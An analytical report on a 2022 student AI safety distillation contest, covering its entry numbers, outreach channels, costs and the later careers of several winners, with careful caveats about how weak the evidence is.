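Students could enter without filling in the interest form, and could enter more than once, so the last column isn't a conversion rate. Richardson did not say how many skipped the form. Berkeley's lower figure might mean that students there signed up more casually, or only that students elsewhere were more likely to skip the form. The numbers are also small enough that, even if every entrant had filled in the form, a gap this wide would come up by chance more than one time in ten.

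About nine-tenths of the entries came from universities other than Berkeley. In *Calling for Student Submissions*, Richardson had planned to do her own outreach at Berkeley and rely on other organisers and the internet elsewhere. If the other 43 entries came from 25 universities, that is fewer than two each, so Berkeley's five is high by comparison. The contest reached many campuses, but on most of them only one or two students finished an entry.

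### How students heard about the contest

Both forms asked students how they had heard about the contest, and the *AIMS Distillation Contest Submission Form* let them tick more than one answer. Richardson published the answers in order of popularity, without the numbers. For the submission form, she gave only the most common answers from students outside Berkeley.

| Order | Interest form, all universities | Submission form, outside Berkeley |
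|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local EA or AI safety group | Digital advertising |
| 2 | Digital advertising | Local EA or AI safety group |
| 3 | Other | A friend |
| 4 | EA Forum | In-class announcement |
| 5 | A friend | Other |
| 6 | Flyer on campus | Astral Codex Ten |
| 7 | In-class announcement | |
| 8 | Reddit | |
| 9 | Discord | |

Local groups did well on both forms, which supports Richardson's advice to get existing groups to remind their members. In-class announcements were seventh on one form and fourth on the other, so they may have been good at reaching students who would finish an entry. But without the numbers, the difference between fourth and seventh could be only two or three people.

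"Digital advertising" was the most common answer among entrants outside Berkeley, but it is harder for other organisers to learn from because Richardson did not say what it covered. It probably wasn't paid Instagram posts, since her group created an account but didn't get round to promoting it before final exams began. Reddit, Discord and the EA Forum were separate answers on the interest form.

At Berkeley, Richardson hired two part-time helpers with backgrounds in computer science there. One knew nothing about effective altruism and the other knew a little. They found the Discord servers, clubs and Reddit threads that Berkeley's computer science students used, and sent them messages about the contest. They also led the work on flyers and tabling (talking to passers-by from a stall).

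Reddit and Discord came last on the interest form, but the helpers' work there may still have been useful. Berkeley students filled in only 30 of the 165 forms, so a channel used mainly on that campus would rank low however well it worked there.

Richardson was most enthusiastic about flyers, which the group put up in common spaces for computer science and mathematics students. She reported that nearly half of the Berkeley entrants had found the contest through them, which would be about two people, since Berkeley had five entries. She also mentioned that three friends of a student in her group had each sent him a photo of a flyer because they thought he might be interested. This is decent evidence that people noticed the flyers, but all three photos went to one student who was already in the group.

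Richardson called tabling "completely ineffective", even with a banner. She thought it probably did so badly because the stall went up late in the semester, when students were revising for finals. The flyers had the same bad timing and still brought in about two entrants, so the comparison is of some use. Flyers may have done better because a student hurrying to the library can photograph one without talking to anyone. Richardson made an exception for events such as club fairs at the start of the year, and one failed stall before exams is little evidence about those.

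Richardson's overall recommendations were reminders from existing groups, in-class announcements and flyers, plus indirect publicity through other organisers, newsletters and blogs. Her group hadn't tried in-class announcements, but she recommended them because they seemed to have worked at other universities. The evidence for these methods is weak, but that doesn't matter very much because they are sensible to try and most are cheap. It would matter if someone used it to decide how to spend a large advertising budget.

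### Advice for running a contest

Richardson's advice about administration is better supported, since much of it comes from problems she had run into herself. In her earlier Berkeley contest she forgot to create an interest form, so she could not contact people before the contest closed. She advised organisers to put the interest form in their advertisements instead of the submission form. Organisers can then remind people about the deadline, compare the number interested with the number who enter, and tell the same people about later events.

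The form is only useful if the organiser follows up. Richardson suggested sending an update about every two weeks, then reminders a week before the deadline, three days before, and on the day itself. Over the six weeks this contest was open, that comes to about six emails. She expected reminders to produce more entries. That is plausible when students have exams to think about, but she published no count of entries before and after each email.

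She found paid help useful, but managing it took work. She set both helpers weekly goals and read their weekly self-evaluations, which let her see whether they were keeping up. Her advice to leave more time for judging also came from experience, as she announced the winners about two months after the final deadline.

### What the contest cost

Richardson estimated that she spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and that everyone else spent about 70 hours combined on advertising, fundraising, collaboration and scoring. That makes 130 to 150 hours, or about three hours per entry. The prizes came to about $9,000. She did not report the helpers' wages.

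The figure of 70 hours may be too low. Two judges read each of the 48 entries, so at 20 minutes per reading, the 96 readings alone would take 32 hours. That leaves 38 hours for everything else, including several weeks of part-time work by two people. Judges who read technical entries carefully could easily have needed longer than 20 minutes.

The total also leaves out the students' time. The submission form included a question about the extra hours they had put in, but Richardson did not publish the answers. Students aren't always good at guessing what they would have done otherwise, but even a rough median would have been useful.

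Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a similar measure that autumn in a quick investigation of very large alignment prizes. The investigation took about 16 hours and came with a warning that it probably contained mistakes. Rethink Priorities guessed that a moderately successful $100 million prize might pay about $570 for each extra hour of research. If the students in Richardson's contest spent an extra ten hours on each entry, the prize money would come to about $19 an hour. The comparison makes the student contest look better than it should, because the larger prize was meant to attract brilliant researchers to unsolved problems, while the students were explaining existing work. The investigation also noted that funders lacked better information about how well existing safety prizes had worked, and Richardson's unpublished answers would have helped a little with that.

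### New people at Berkeley

Richardson thought the time would be worth it if the contest led a few more people into AI safety careers, or gave researchers opportunities they would otherwise have missed. Her upper estimate was 150 hours, which is less than four weeks of full-time work. If the contest led even one person to start such a career a year earlier, the field would gain many times that amount of work.

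Her best evidence comes from her own campus. She found two talented computer science students through the earlier seven-entry contest who had never come across AI safety and wanted to learn more. After the distillation contest, a couple of the Berkeley entrants who were new to her group joined its summer reading groups or came to its socials, and one was about to attend EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference.

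This is a good result for a student group, since people usually get more involved through reading groups and conferences, and the newcomers came voluntarily after the contest. But "newcomer" here means new to the Berkeley group, so it would include a student who had already spent a year reading about alignment alone. These early results also covered only about two months, which is too short to show whether a newcomer's interest would last beyond the summer and lead to a career.

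Nearly all the entrants were at other universities, so Richardson planned to send the organisers there a feedback form asking whether the contest had brought in new people for them too. No results from it seem to have appeared. She also promised a platform for effective altruism contests, with a demonstration site that she hoped to have up within a couple of weeks, and a bundle of materials from the distillation contest, which she meant to put on the platform so that anyone could run their own version. Neither seems to have appeared. *All of Aris's Comments + Replies*, which collects her LessWrong comments under the name Aris, covers a later student contest and questions from applicants to a scholars programme, but does not mention the platform or the feedback form.

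### Finding able people and changing what they do

Richardson also reported that people had asked for the winners' details to invite them to events. When others asked her to recommend promising students, she could now point to something the students had done. She asked Wentworth for feedback and reported that the winning student had been judged to be at about the right level for the SERI MATS mentoring programme. She took this to suggest that the contest could, to some degree, identify people who might be talented at AI safety research.

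She did not say who made the judgement, though it was presumably Wentworth. Khoja's entry explained Wentworth's own research programme, so he was unusually well placed to judge whether Khoja understood it. But this judgement covered only one person. To show that the contest results distinguished stronger candidates from weaker ones, somebody would also have had to assess lower-placed students without knowing their rank. If most of the 48 entrants were at the right level, knowing who won first prize added little information.

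A contest can also find able people without changing what they do. A student who was already heading for alignment research might enter, win and carry on as before. The prize would still help funders and mentors notice that student, which has some value, but it wouldn't add a researcher to the field. Richardson's records contain a fair amount of information about finding people, but almost none about changing their plans. Her mailing list included both entrants and people who had shown interest but never entered, so she could have learned more by writing to all of them a year later to ask what they were working on and what had led them there.

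### What the winners did next

By 2026, at least three of the eight students who won $500 or more had gone on to work in AI safety: the two top winners and Callum McDougall (whose surname Richardson spelled with one "l"). People who stay in a field are much easier to trace than people who leave it, and this report doesn't account for the later work of the other five. All three had also been keen enough in 2022 to write a technical explanation during exam season, so they might have entered the field without the contest.

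Khoja does technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Khoja*. The computer science bibliography dblp's *Adam Khoja* lists papers from 2024 and 2025, most with many co-authors. Khoja was the third of twelve authors on *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. Another paper introduced MASK, a test meant to separate a model's honesty from its accuracy, so that a model that is simply wrong doesn't count as lying. *Utility Engineering*, the closest in subject to the winning entry, examines whether AI systems' preferences are consistent enough to describe with a utility function. Khoja also wrote an article for AI Frontiers in October 2025 about the remaining obstacles to artificial general intelligence.

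MATS, which served as a point of comparison for the first-prize winner in 2022, now lists Wu, the runner-up, as a mentor. It describes Wu as an alignment researcher at OpenAI who previously directed Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. Wu wrote *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* with Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, and the machine learning conference ICLR selected it as a spotlight paper in 2025. It is about estimating the chance that a model will produce an output so rare that ordinary sampling would probably never turn it up. This matters for safety because a model might behave well in every test and still fail badly on one input in a billion. Wu's contest entry was also about unusual inputs that make a network fail, but *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* doesn't mention the contest.

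McDougall has probably come closest to the kind of career Wentworth had called for. In *Callum McDougall*, McDougall describes founding ARENA, a programme that teaches the technical skills needed for AI safety work. McDougall then spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, before moving to Google DeepMind. McDougall also kept writing explanations, including an account of how ARENA's course material gets made and an analogy for understanding transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Much of this is the kind of exposition Wentworth cared about, though it grew into a course instead of a series of distillations.

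McDougall is also the only one of the three known to have said what the contest changed. McDougall's entry, *MIRI Conversations* (2022), explains a debate about whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden. McDougall had admired Scott Alexander's summary of an earlier part of the debate, had been thinking for a while about trying something similar, and called the contest's announcement "my signal to give it a go". So the contest probably deserves some credit for the text, at least for its timing.

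McDougall did not credit the contest with leading to this career, and there are signs that the career had already begun. On 24 April 2022, the day after Richardson announced the contest on the EA Forum, McDougall posted there asking how to build machine learning engineering skills for alignment work. In the contest entry, McDougall thanked five people for feedback, including Arthur Conmy. Three years later, Conmy and McDougall were listed first and second on the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying the internal workings of Google's Gemma models.
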